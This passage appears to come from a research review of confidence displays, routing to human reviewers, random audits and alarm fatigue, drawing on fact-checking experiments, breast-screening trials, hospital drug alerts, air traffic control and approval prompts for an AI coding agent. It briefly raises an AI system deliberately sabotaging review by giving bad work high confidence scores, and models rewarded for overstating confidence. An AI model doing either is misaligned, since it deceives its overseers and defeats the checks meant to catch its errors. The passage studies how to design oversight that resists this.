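If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the expert's final estimate is 50%, the expert has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and that its influence grew under time pressure. A yes-or-no measure of automation bias would have missed this increase.

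The experiment recorded the experts' confidence but did not test the effect of showing them the AI's confidence. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. Experts who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in a decision made with AI is therefore a poor sign that they judged the case independently.

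### Why better-placed trust may not raise accuracy

Trust can follow the confidence score closely without improving decisions, as in the income experiment. This is the main objection to trust calibration, which supporters of confidence displays often cite as a benefit. The LSAT experiment also found no gain in accuracy from showing probabilities. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a study in which neither confidence scores nor explanations had a significant effect on joint human–AI performance. Trust that follows the score is also misplaced when the score is wrong, as in the early trials with the overconfident AI.

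Zhang and colleagues explain their result by noting that the same cases were hard for both the workers and the AI. The workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, they were right to doubt its prediction, but their own was no better. When its confidence was high, they usually agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few decisions.

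This explanation also suggests when a confidence display could help. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on 50 high-confidence cases and 55% accurate on 50 low-confidence ones, and a person accepts all the high-confidence answers. The table shows how the outcome depends on what the person does with the low-confidence answers.

| Response to the 50 low-confidence cases | Right answers in all 100 cases |
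|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 75 |
| Use own judgement, right 50% of the time | 72.5 |
| Check evidence that gives the right answer 75% of the time | 85 |
| Check evidence that always gives the right answer | 97.5 |

The person's trust in the AI is equally well calibrated in the last three rows, but accuracy ranges from slightly worse than the AI's to nearly perfect. The income experiment resembled the second row, since the workers couldn't find out more about a doubtful case. Zhang and colleagues told some workers the marital status of the person whose income they were predicting, which the AI didn't know, but this didn't help enough to change the result.

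So the objection holds where people can rely only on their own opinion. It is much weaker where a check produces new evidence, as it did in the plant experiment with pictures of the containers. In Li and Steyvers' earlier experiment, however, better scores helped people who had only their own view of the dots, perhaps because the AI made many low-confidence errors that they could correct.

An AI's confidence score helps people decide how far to trust the AI, but they also have to know how far to trust themselves, which was the main difficulty in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence rejected AI advice they should have accepted. It also cites research by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated confidence in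 themselves relied on AI more sensibly.

### Deciding first, or asking for help

If an AI's answer keeps people from forming their own opinion, a designer can hide it until they have one. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. Seeing it raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, still below the 76% or so that they had been told the AI achieved. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting AI answer fell by 42%. Deciding first lets people compare their own opinion with the AI's, but it can also make them cling to a wrong one. The workers in the income experiment also decided first, and confidence scores didn't make them more accurate.

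Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, directly compared different timings of an aid. Students searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The aid drew a red box around suspicious areas, but it marked the wrong place on 20 of the images with cancer and nothing on another 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images. In one experiment, 20 students used the aid both with the boxes shown alongside the image and with the boxes held back until they had answered, after which they always saw the image again with any boxes added.

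Students missed fewer cancers when they searched first, especially when the box was in the wrong place, and they did not make more false alarms. This is the best evidence here that having people search before they see the aid can reduce automation bias. But searching first also gave students a second look at every image, which might have helped even without the aid. Kunar also cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people initially searched less of an image when they knew an aid would follow.

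*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that interfaces designed to make people think before they accept an answer have reduced over-reliance, but often made the system less usable and less satisfying. A warning is less intrusive. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that a mild warning about the aid's errors had no effect. A stronger warning to ignore the aid reduced both false alarms and the number of cancers people missed when the aid's box was in the wrong place. When cancers were rare, it reduced only false alarms. A general warning doesn't identify which boxes to doubt, but a graded signal could.

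Letting users choose whether to see the aid worked less well. In Kunar's other experiment, students gave a first answer and could then ask to see the aid, but they asked for it on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, though they also raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). They were not significantly more likely to ask for help when there was a cancer (40% of images) than when there wasn't (35%). Someone who has overlooked a cancer has no particular reason to ask for a second opinion. A system with a good confidence score could instead show its boxes automatically when the score strongly contradicts the reader's first answer, but Kunar did not test this.

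## Is confidence better shown to reviewers or used to choose what they review?

Kunar's students had to decide when to consult the aid. A reviewer who sees a confidence score beside every output also has to decide which scores are low enough to justify a closer look. Routing software makes that decision instead, accepting outputs above a confidence threshold and sending the rest to a person, who may never see the score. How people interpret the score therefore doesn't matter, but the threshold has to be right, and nobody looks at the outputs above it.

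### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested both uses of confidence at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's replies to real users was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated each sentence, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer.

The researchers trained a Gemini model to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations as evidence, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

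The researchers recruited 475 human raters through the site Prolific, without selecting them for skill in fact-checking. Without help from the AI, the raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote.) The AI was right 87.7% of the time, so replacing it with people would have lowered accuracy.

However, the AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using the human majority vote on these sentences and the AI's verdict on all the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People therefore corrected a net of about 30 errors by rating 15% of the sentences.

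Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which tends to make a result look better than it would on new data. But a range of thresholds below 74% also did better than the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### What to show people on the doubtful cases

When a doubtful case reaches a person, the designer must still decide how much of the AI's work to show. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 doubtful sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

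| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that made people significantly more accurate overall. They helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people much less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, which is over-reliance in the strict sense.

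Paying raters for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance on the AI. Some raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. This made unaided raters more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters. Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, possibly because they had so much to read.

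The experiment is good evidence that confidence scores failed to prevent over-reliance, but not that they made it worse. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence score, but not its reasoning, did significantly worse than unaided raters. People who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse, but the two effects may have been almost the same size. The verdict with confidence reduced the odds of a right answer by about 30%, and the verdict alone reduced them by somewhere between 16% and 29%. Among people who also saw the evidence and reasoning, the reduction was 47% with the confidence score and 54% without it.

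The confidence scores also varied little, from 50% to 62%, because the 280 sentences were the ones with the lowest confidence. Raters could not use such small differences to decide which verdicts to trust, so the scores could serve at most as a warning about all of them. Raters did see slightly more variation than this, because they also judged sentences with scores of up to 75%, which this analysis left out. A confidence display that is useful across all of an AI's outputs can become nearly useless when reviewers see only the low-confidence ones.

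Raters also took longer with every kind of display than they did unaided, and seemed to take even longer when the display included confidence.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, to take majority votes. Using these votes for the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% with the earlier votes made without evidence. But anyone who had taken part before could join this round, so some of the improvement probably came from practice.

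A later round supports that explanation. By then, unaided raters were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%, and showing evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. Showing the full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Routing still worked, and overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided majority votes and 90.5% with votes from people who saw the evidence. A company that tests a display on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they are experienced.

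### Testing routing and display separately

Jain and colleagues mostly studied displays on cases that routing had already selected. Agarwal and colleagues tested displays and routing separately and together in their fact-checking experiment.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw the probability that GPT-4o gave to each statement being true, and the researchers estimated how often people were right at each probability. Call this V(x), where x is the displayed probability. Someone who simply followed the AI would be right with probability x by answering "true" and 1 − x by answering "false". The best achievable accuracy at each probability is therefore:

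the largest of V(x), x and 1 − x

If V(x) is the largest, a person should decide. Otherwise the AI should.

When the AI gave a probability of 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. When it gave 24%, always answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time, while people were right about 73% of the time. People did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. These losses nearly cancelled out the gains in between, so people's overall accuracy (73.5%) was almost the same as the AI's (73.3%).

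People trusted their own evidence too much, and they also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it rated at 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort made people's own evidence only slightly worse.

By this calculation, the best policy lets the AI decide when it is confident and gives people the other statements, about 45% of the total, together with the AI's probability. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried this policy and four others. The table shows the results for the four that combine routing and display in different ways, with the AI alone for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

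| Who decides | AI's probability | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Hidden | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything | Shown | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Hidden | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Shown | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% | 0 |

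In this experiment, routing was clearly a better use of the confidence score than showing it to people. Routing raised accuracy by 5.8 points when the score was hidden and by 2.6 points when it was shown, and it reduced people's working time by more than half. Showing the score raised accuracy by 3.4 points when people decided everything, but with routing it added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

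Agarwal and colleagues still recommend showing people the probability on the cases they receive, because V(x) is lowest near the middle and curves upwards on both sides. If half the statements in a set have a probability of 24% and half have 81%, people who see these numbers are right about 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. People who know only that about half of the statements are true would be right about 63% of the time. Hiding the number lowers accuracy this much because the two probabilities are far apart. Between 33% and 69%, the curve is nearly flat, so showing the number helps little. The display in the DeepMind experiment had the same limitation.

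The probability did not mislead people on the doubtful cases, unlike the AI's reasoning in the DeepMind experiment. This may be because a probability near 50% favours neither answer, whereas the DeepMind raters saw a definite verdict with an argument for it, even when half of the AI's runs disagreed.

People have less to add when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and giving it web search. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability as before. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people decided every case and saw Sol's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best routing policy would send 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7% accuracy.

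Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. The AI was therefore probably right in some of the cases that seem to need a person.

### Routing in breast screening

Radiologists have tested routing on a much larger scale and with more at stake. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI first gave each one a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That means about 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2,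 a reduction of 45%.

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured 44.2% reduction in workload. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate doesn't prove that fewer dangerous cancers go unnoticed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Even in a trial of almost 106,000 women, a difference this small could be due to chance. The trial does show that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, within the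 margin the researchers had set. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from routing. Lund University, where many of the researchers work, says the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. Routing alone only removed second readings, which should not help radiologists find more cancers. The extra detections probably came from the marks, or from radiologists taking more care over images they knew had a high score.

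A British study called GEMINI separated the two uses more clearly. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior radiologists reviewed her mammogram again with the suspicious areas marked. This kind of routing only adds reviews, so it saves no work, but no mammogram gets less attention than before.

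Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women that went further than MASAI in reducing human review. Under the study's AI strategy, no radiologist read the examinations that the AI rated as low-risk, and two radiologists read each of the others with the AI's help. This reduced workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it also raised the share of women recalled for more tests from 4.8% to 5.5%, too large an increase for the study to conclude that recall was no worse.

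*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a similar proposal from Norway, which researchers tested on 30,724 past examinations. Having radiologists read only the high-risk examinations would have cut readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

England launched a larger trial in November 2026. It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

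### The errors that nobody sees

The main objection to routing is that people can't catch errors in cases they never see. The DeepMind figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences that routing did not send to people. Even if the raters had judged all 280 doubtful sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

Mammograms have the same problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports the AI scores of past breast cancers in Norway. The AI gave its top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had one reader instead of two. A newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but not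 to a larger share of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, in which case a second reader would not have helped.

Keeping people involved does not necessarily prevent confident errors, though. The human majority in the first DeepMind round would have made about 290 errors on the 1,638 confident sentences, compared with the AI's 125. Displaying the score also does not ensure that people check the answers. In the chemical plant, people skipped the check on most red alarms, and a reviewer can similarly accept every answer marked "95%" without checking it.

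If routing sends people only the doubtful cases, the company learns nothing about whether the confident ones are still right. The threshold may also stop being suitable when the cases change, and without that information the company could miss it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran on live cases at 12 British sites, the data differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold. Jain and colleagues add a more speculative concern, that future AI systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process. If high confidence lets an output avoid review, such a system could hide bad work by giving it a high score.

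### Auditing a random sample of confident cases

One answer to this objection is to send people a random sample of the confident cases as well. If a share p of these cases are wrong, the chance that n audits find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the company therefore needs:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With an error rate of 1%, this comes to 299 audits. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ p, which gives 300.

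| Error rate among confident cases | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 7.6% (the DeepMind experiment) | 38 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of audits needed is about the same whether the company has 10,000 confident cases or 10 million. But a small company may take a long time to reach it. If it has 1,000 confident cases a day and audits one in every hundred, 299 audits take a month, and the error rate could rise in the meantime.

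Finding one error doesn't show that the rate is as high as 1%. If the true rate were 0.2%, 299 audits would still have a 45% chance of finding an error. Telling an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one takes more audits. A company that accepts a rate of 1% and wants to know if it doubles could do 1,000 audits and investigate if it finds 16 or more errors. It would have about a 5% chance of investigating needlessly at a rate of 1%, and about an 84% chance of noticing a rate of 2%.

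These calculations assume that auditors make no mistakes. If they recognise only 60% of errors, roughly the rate at which unaided DeepMind raters were right when the AI was wrong, the company needs about 500 audits instead of 299. False alarms are a bigger problem, because an auditor who wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs would report about 15 of them as errors in 299 audits, alongside three real errors. Audits therefore need a more reliable check than ordinary review, such as several trained fact-checkers for each case, or at least a second opinion on every reported error.

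Auditors should also not know which cases had high confidence. People in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident, and an auditor who expects to find nothing may do the same. The company can avoid this by mixing the audited cases with the doubtful ones and hiding the scores.

Random audits take time that reviewers could spend on doubtful cases, but the loss can be small. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 100 errors and a d′ of 1, checking the 200 least confident outputs finds 51 errors. If the reviewer checks the 180 least confident and picks the other 20 at random from the rest, they find about 49. After 15 such batches, the company has 300 random audits and has missed about 25 to 30 errors it would otherwise have found.

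Random audits can also weaken the incentive to overstate confidence that arises when training rewards a model for every accepted output. In the earlier example, a model with a 60% chance of being right could expect 0.6 points with honest confidence and a full point with overstated confidence. If the company audits a share q of confident outputs, and for each error found it withholds the point and deducts P more, honesty pays better when:

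q × (1 + P) > 1

At a 5% audit rate, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the reward for an accepted output. A small audit with no extra penalty would hardly change the incentive.

An audit measures how common confident errors are, but it leaves most of them in place. If 1% of 100,000 confident outputs are wrong, auditing 299 of them will find about three of the 1,000 errors. That may be enough to show that a company should raise its confidence threshold and send more cases to people, but it is little protection where a single error could do serious harm. MASAI addressed this by having at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial could also count the cancers that came to light later, a check that few other uses of AI have, but this took years. Women joined in 2021 and 2022, and the interval cancer results did not appear until January 2026.

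## Does grading relieve alarm fatigue or add to it?

Grading alone changes the labels on alerts but, unlike routing, doesn't reduce the number that reach a person. Whether it relieves alarm fatigue depends on why people have stopped responding. They may have learned to distrust alerts because of false ones (the cry-wolf effect), or they may be worn out by the number of interruptions, whether the alerts are true or false.

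Suppose a nurse gets 100 alerts in a shift and 5 of them need action. A graded version marks 10 alerts red, of which 4 need action, and the other 90 yellow. The nurse has more reason to trust a red alert, because 40% of red alerts need action, compared with 5% of all alerts. But colour alone doesn't reduce the number of interruptions. If each alert takes 20 seconds to silence and recover from, the 100 alerts take 33 minutes of the shift with or without grading. If the yellow alerts waited silently in a list instead, the interruptions would take about three minutes.

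Grading can even add to alarm fatigue. Designers may use a mild grade to show cases that a binary system would have left out, which lowers the lowest alert threshold and increases the number of alerts.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) set out to test two possible causes of alarm fatigue: overload, which includes the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Clear grades could reduce the effort of sorting alerts, but a graded alert that keeps reappearing is just as repetitive as an ungraded one.

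### Sorting drug alerts by severity

Real problems are much rarer in most working systems than in the laboratory, so even most top-grade alerts can be false alarms. Some of the largest studies come from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and records how they respond. A doctor accepts an alert by cancelling one of the two drugs and overrides it by prescribing both.

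*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals over the same year. Both used the same service to check for interactions, but only one displayed the alerts in tiers of severity. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors accepted 29% at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. They accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital, but only because these were hard stops, which don't let the doctor go ahead. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, and doctors also accepted 29% of these at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other.

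Two hospitals can differ in many ways besides their alerts. A slide on the same data, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital were less fatigued because fewer of the alerts interrupted them. If so, the benefit came at least partly from a lower volume of interruptions.

*Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) followed one Boston hospital that moved away from tiered interruptions when it switched to a commercial system in May 2015. The old software blocked the most severe drug combinations, required a reason before a doctor could override a moderate alert, and showed mild alerts as a line of text that didn't interrupt. The new system, as the hospital configured it, interrupted doctors for all three tiers and distinguished them only by colour, icon and label. Interruptions about drug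 interactions rose from about 2 per 100 orders to 11.

| Hospital and system | Most severe alerts accepted | Moderate alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Paterno and colleagues: no tiers | 34% | 10% |
| Paterno and colleagues: tiers with hard stops | 100% | 29% |
| Wright and colleagues: old system, tiers with hard stops | 100% | 29.3% |
| Wright and colleagues: new system, tiers in label only | 8.4% | 7.5% |

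The new system is the closest of the four to the plant's graded alarms, where a grade was only a colour and a message. People in the plant treated the grades very differently, but the Boston doctors responded to the top two tiers almost identically. People may not need labels to tell alerts apart. Doctors at the hospital without tiers accepted severe alerts more than three times as often as moderate ones, presumably because they recognised the dangerous combinations.

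Acceptance in Boston fell partly because the new system used a much larger list of interactions, many of them less important. But it also fell for the same pairs of drugs. Doctors had accepted 31.7% of alerts about taking the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, and now accepted 17.9%. The new system also showed its alerts later, in a batch, when the doctor was ready to sign the order, and one click could dismiss them all. Wright and colleagues think that such workflow features, including the weak distinction between tiers, probably mattered more than alert fatigue.

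In March 2016 the hospital hid the mild alerts unless a doctor asked to see them, which halved the number of interruptions about drug interactions. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for moderate ones. The remaining alerts looked the same as before, so the change was nearly a test of volume alone. The effect was small, but doctors still got alerts about allergies, doses and other matters, so total medication alerts fell only from about 35 per 100 orders to 28. Wright and colleagues also suggest that when users have stopped trusting an alert system, reducing the number of alerts may not be enough to restore their trust.

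*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a larger cut at a Baltimore hospital, which switched off all interaction alerts below the "severe" level in January 2014. The study focused on orders that triggered only one alert. Among these, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 in the five months before the change to 4,461 in the five months after, and the share accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

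The rise could come from averaging alone, with no change in how staff behaved. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the overall rate would have been about 2.1% before the change and 3.9% after it. The study acknowledges that it couldn't separate the two severities in the earlier data. Other kinds of alert are a fairer test because the hospital did not change them. If the number of alerts had been wearing staff down, they should have accepted more of these once interaction alerts became rarer. But acceptance of duplicate prescription warnings stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

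### Severity is not likelihood

A drug alert's tier describes how much harm an interaction could do, not how likely it is to harm this patient, which is what a likelihood alarm would estimate. Suppose one combination of drugs kills one patient in 100,000, and another makes one in 20 moderately ill. Severity tiers would rank the first combination higher, but the second does five times as much harm on average, even if a death counts as 1,000 times as bad as the illness.

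Severity tiers may not cure distrust, the kind of alarm fatigue that grading should be able to ease. A doctor who overrides hundreds of red alerts without seeing any harm can learn that red alerts are safe to ignore. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that one hospital's software had classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed some of these overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the prescribers' decisions seem to have been reasonable.

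*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found a similar result outside hospitals, with only one alert in eleven justifying action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant to the patient, or the doctor was already dealing with the problem.

For the same reason, a high override rate is poor evidence of fatigue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed studies in which the share of interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. A better alert system would reduce inappropriate overrides, but the total override rate doesn't show whether those have fallen.

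### Bedside monitors

According to *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, only 10–20% of clinical alarms require any intervention, and an intensive care unit may have hundreds of alarms a day. The review argues that the greatest danger arises when staff come to assume, without thinking about it, that no alarm is likely to be life-threatening, rather than when they consciously dismiss one.

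The survey *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found that alarm fatigue rose with the share of alarms that needed no action. The average fatigue score was 27.6 where this share was below 30% and 35.4 where it was above 70%. This fits the idea that useless alarms make nurses distrust alarms. But a unit with a larger share of useless alarms probably also has more alarms in total, so the strain of dealing with more alarms could explain the result equally well.

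Some hospital staff avoid alert fatigue by giving up on the alerts or switching them off. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one interviewee reported no fatigue from alerts that were too poor to rely on. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 reported mostly negative effects. In some cases, staff disabled the alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses could not sustain the burden. If a hospital measured fatigue only by asking nurses how tired they were of alarms, it might count both situations as successes.

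Researchers don't agree on how to measure fatigue, either. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* found 27 methods, 16 of them questionnaires, so few of the results can be compared. A questionnaire also can't show whether a nurse missed an important alarm.

The larger obstacle is that hospitals rarely change one thing at a time. A better sensor reduces both false alarms and the total number of alarms, so a study of its effects can't separate distrust of the alarms from fatigue caused by their number. Staff change as well, and the Baltimore study mentions that the trainee doctors before and after the change may have been different people. To separate the causes, a hospital could randomly assign wards to four versions of the same alarm system, with or without grades and with the alerts least likely to be real either shown or hidden. Comparing wards with and without grades would show the effect of grades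 when the number of alerts is held constant. None of the hospital studies here used this design.

### Air traffic control

Software alerts air traffic controllers when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together or when an aircraft is too low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from American facilities. Controllers at centres that handle aircraft between airports did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts or 91% of the low-altitude warnings. None of these cases led to an operational error, such as aircraft passing too close together.

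When controllers responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert in 67% of cases, so these figures don't necessarily show that they were ignoring alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were not useful to controllers, even though the software had followed its rules correctly. Many were nuisance alerts about real situations that the controller already had under control. A likelihood grade would not help with these alerts, because it could correctly show that a conflict was probable without giving the controller any useful information.

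Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, directly tested whether false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones. Of the 497 conflict alerts they studied, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true alerts and no more likely to ignore them, and aircraft there did not lose safe separation more often. Ruskin, Rice and Corvin (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, attribute this to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the traffic.

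Controllers, like the pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, can see the traffic all the time, so they depend less on the alert than a nurse outside a patient's room does. Things can go badly wrong where people do depend on an alarm. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas alarm system was out of use for a year before the 2010 disaster so that false alarms would not disturb the crew at night.

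Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended better ways to suppress alerts, to reduce their number, and graded alerts, to make the remaining ones less disruptive. Their example grades alerts by how soon the aircraft will come too close. A distant conflict would add two flashing red letters to the aircraft's label on the screen, with no sound. As the conflict came nearer, the whole label would turn red and a slow, low tone would start. An imminent conflict would bring faster flashing and a faster, higher tone. This grading could reduce alarm fatigue without reducing the number of alerts, because the most common grade would also be the least intrusive.

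### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents can face similarly frequent interruptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue". By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

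A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve out of habit. If one command in 50 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 98% of commands. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while they have little reason to disagree with a routine command.

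Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

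The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random, so the fall may instead reflect that testers who approved quickly reached more prompts. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why five out of six testers missed the dangerous command even near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. The prompts also gave them little reason to expect danger, since the agent asked about safe and dangerous commands in the same way.

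Like the nurses who disabled their alarms, many users have ended the fatigue by avoiding the prompts, and so have given up the protection. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips all permission checks. Almost half of those who use the agent from the command line have written rules that approve certain commands in advance.

Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, prompts users for permission much less often. Routine actions such as reading files go ahead without a check. A separate AI model assesses actions that could do more damage and blocks those it classifies as risky. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or prompts the user for permission. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. At one company that uses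 auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action.

This design uses risk to decide whether to interrupt, so the user doesn't see most of the grading. It should ease both kinds of fatigue, because the user gets fewer prompts and the remaining ones are more likely to matter. In the same experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen, and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

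That comparison is between a person and the checker, though, so it doesn't show whether people pay more attention to prompts when they get fewer. Anthropic could test this by showing the same dangerous command to users who had seen many prompts and to users who had seen only a few risky ones. The Boston hospital's experience suggests that the improvement might be modest among people who already click through prompts out of habit.

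Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were not flagged.

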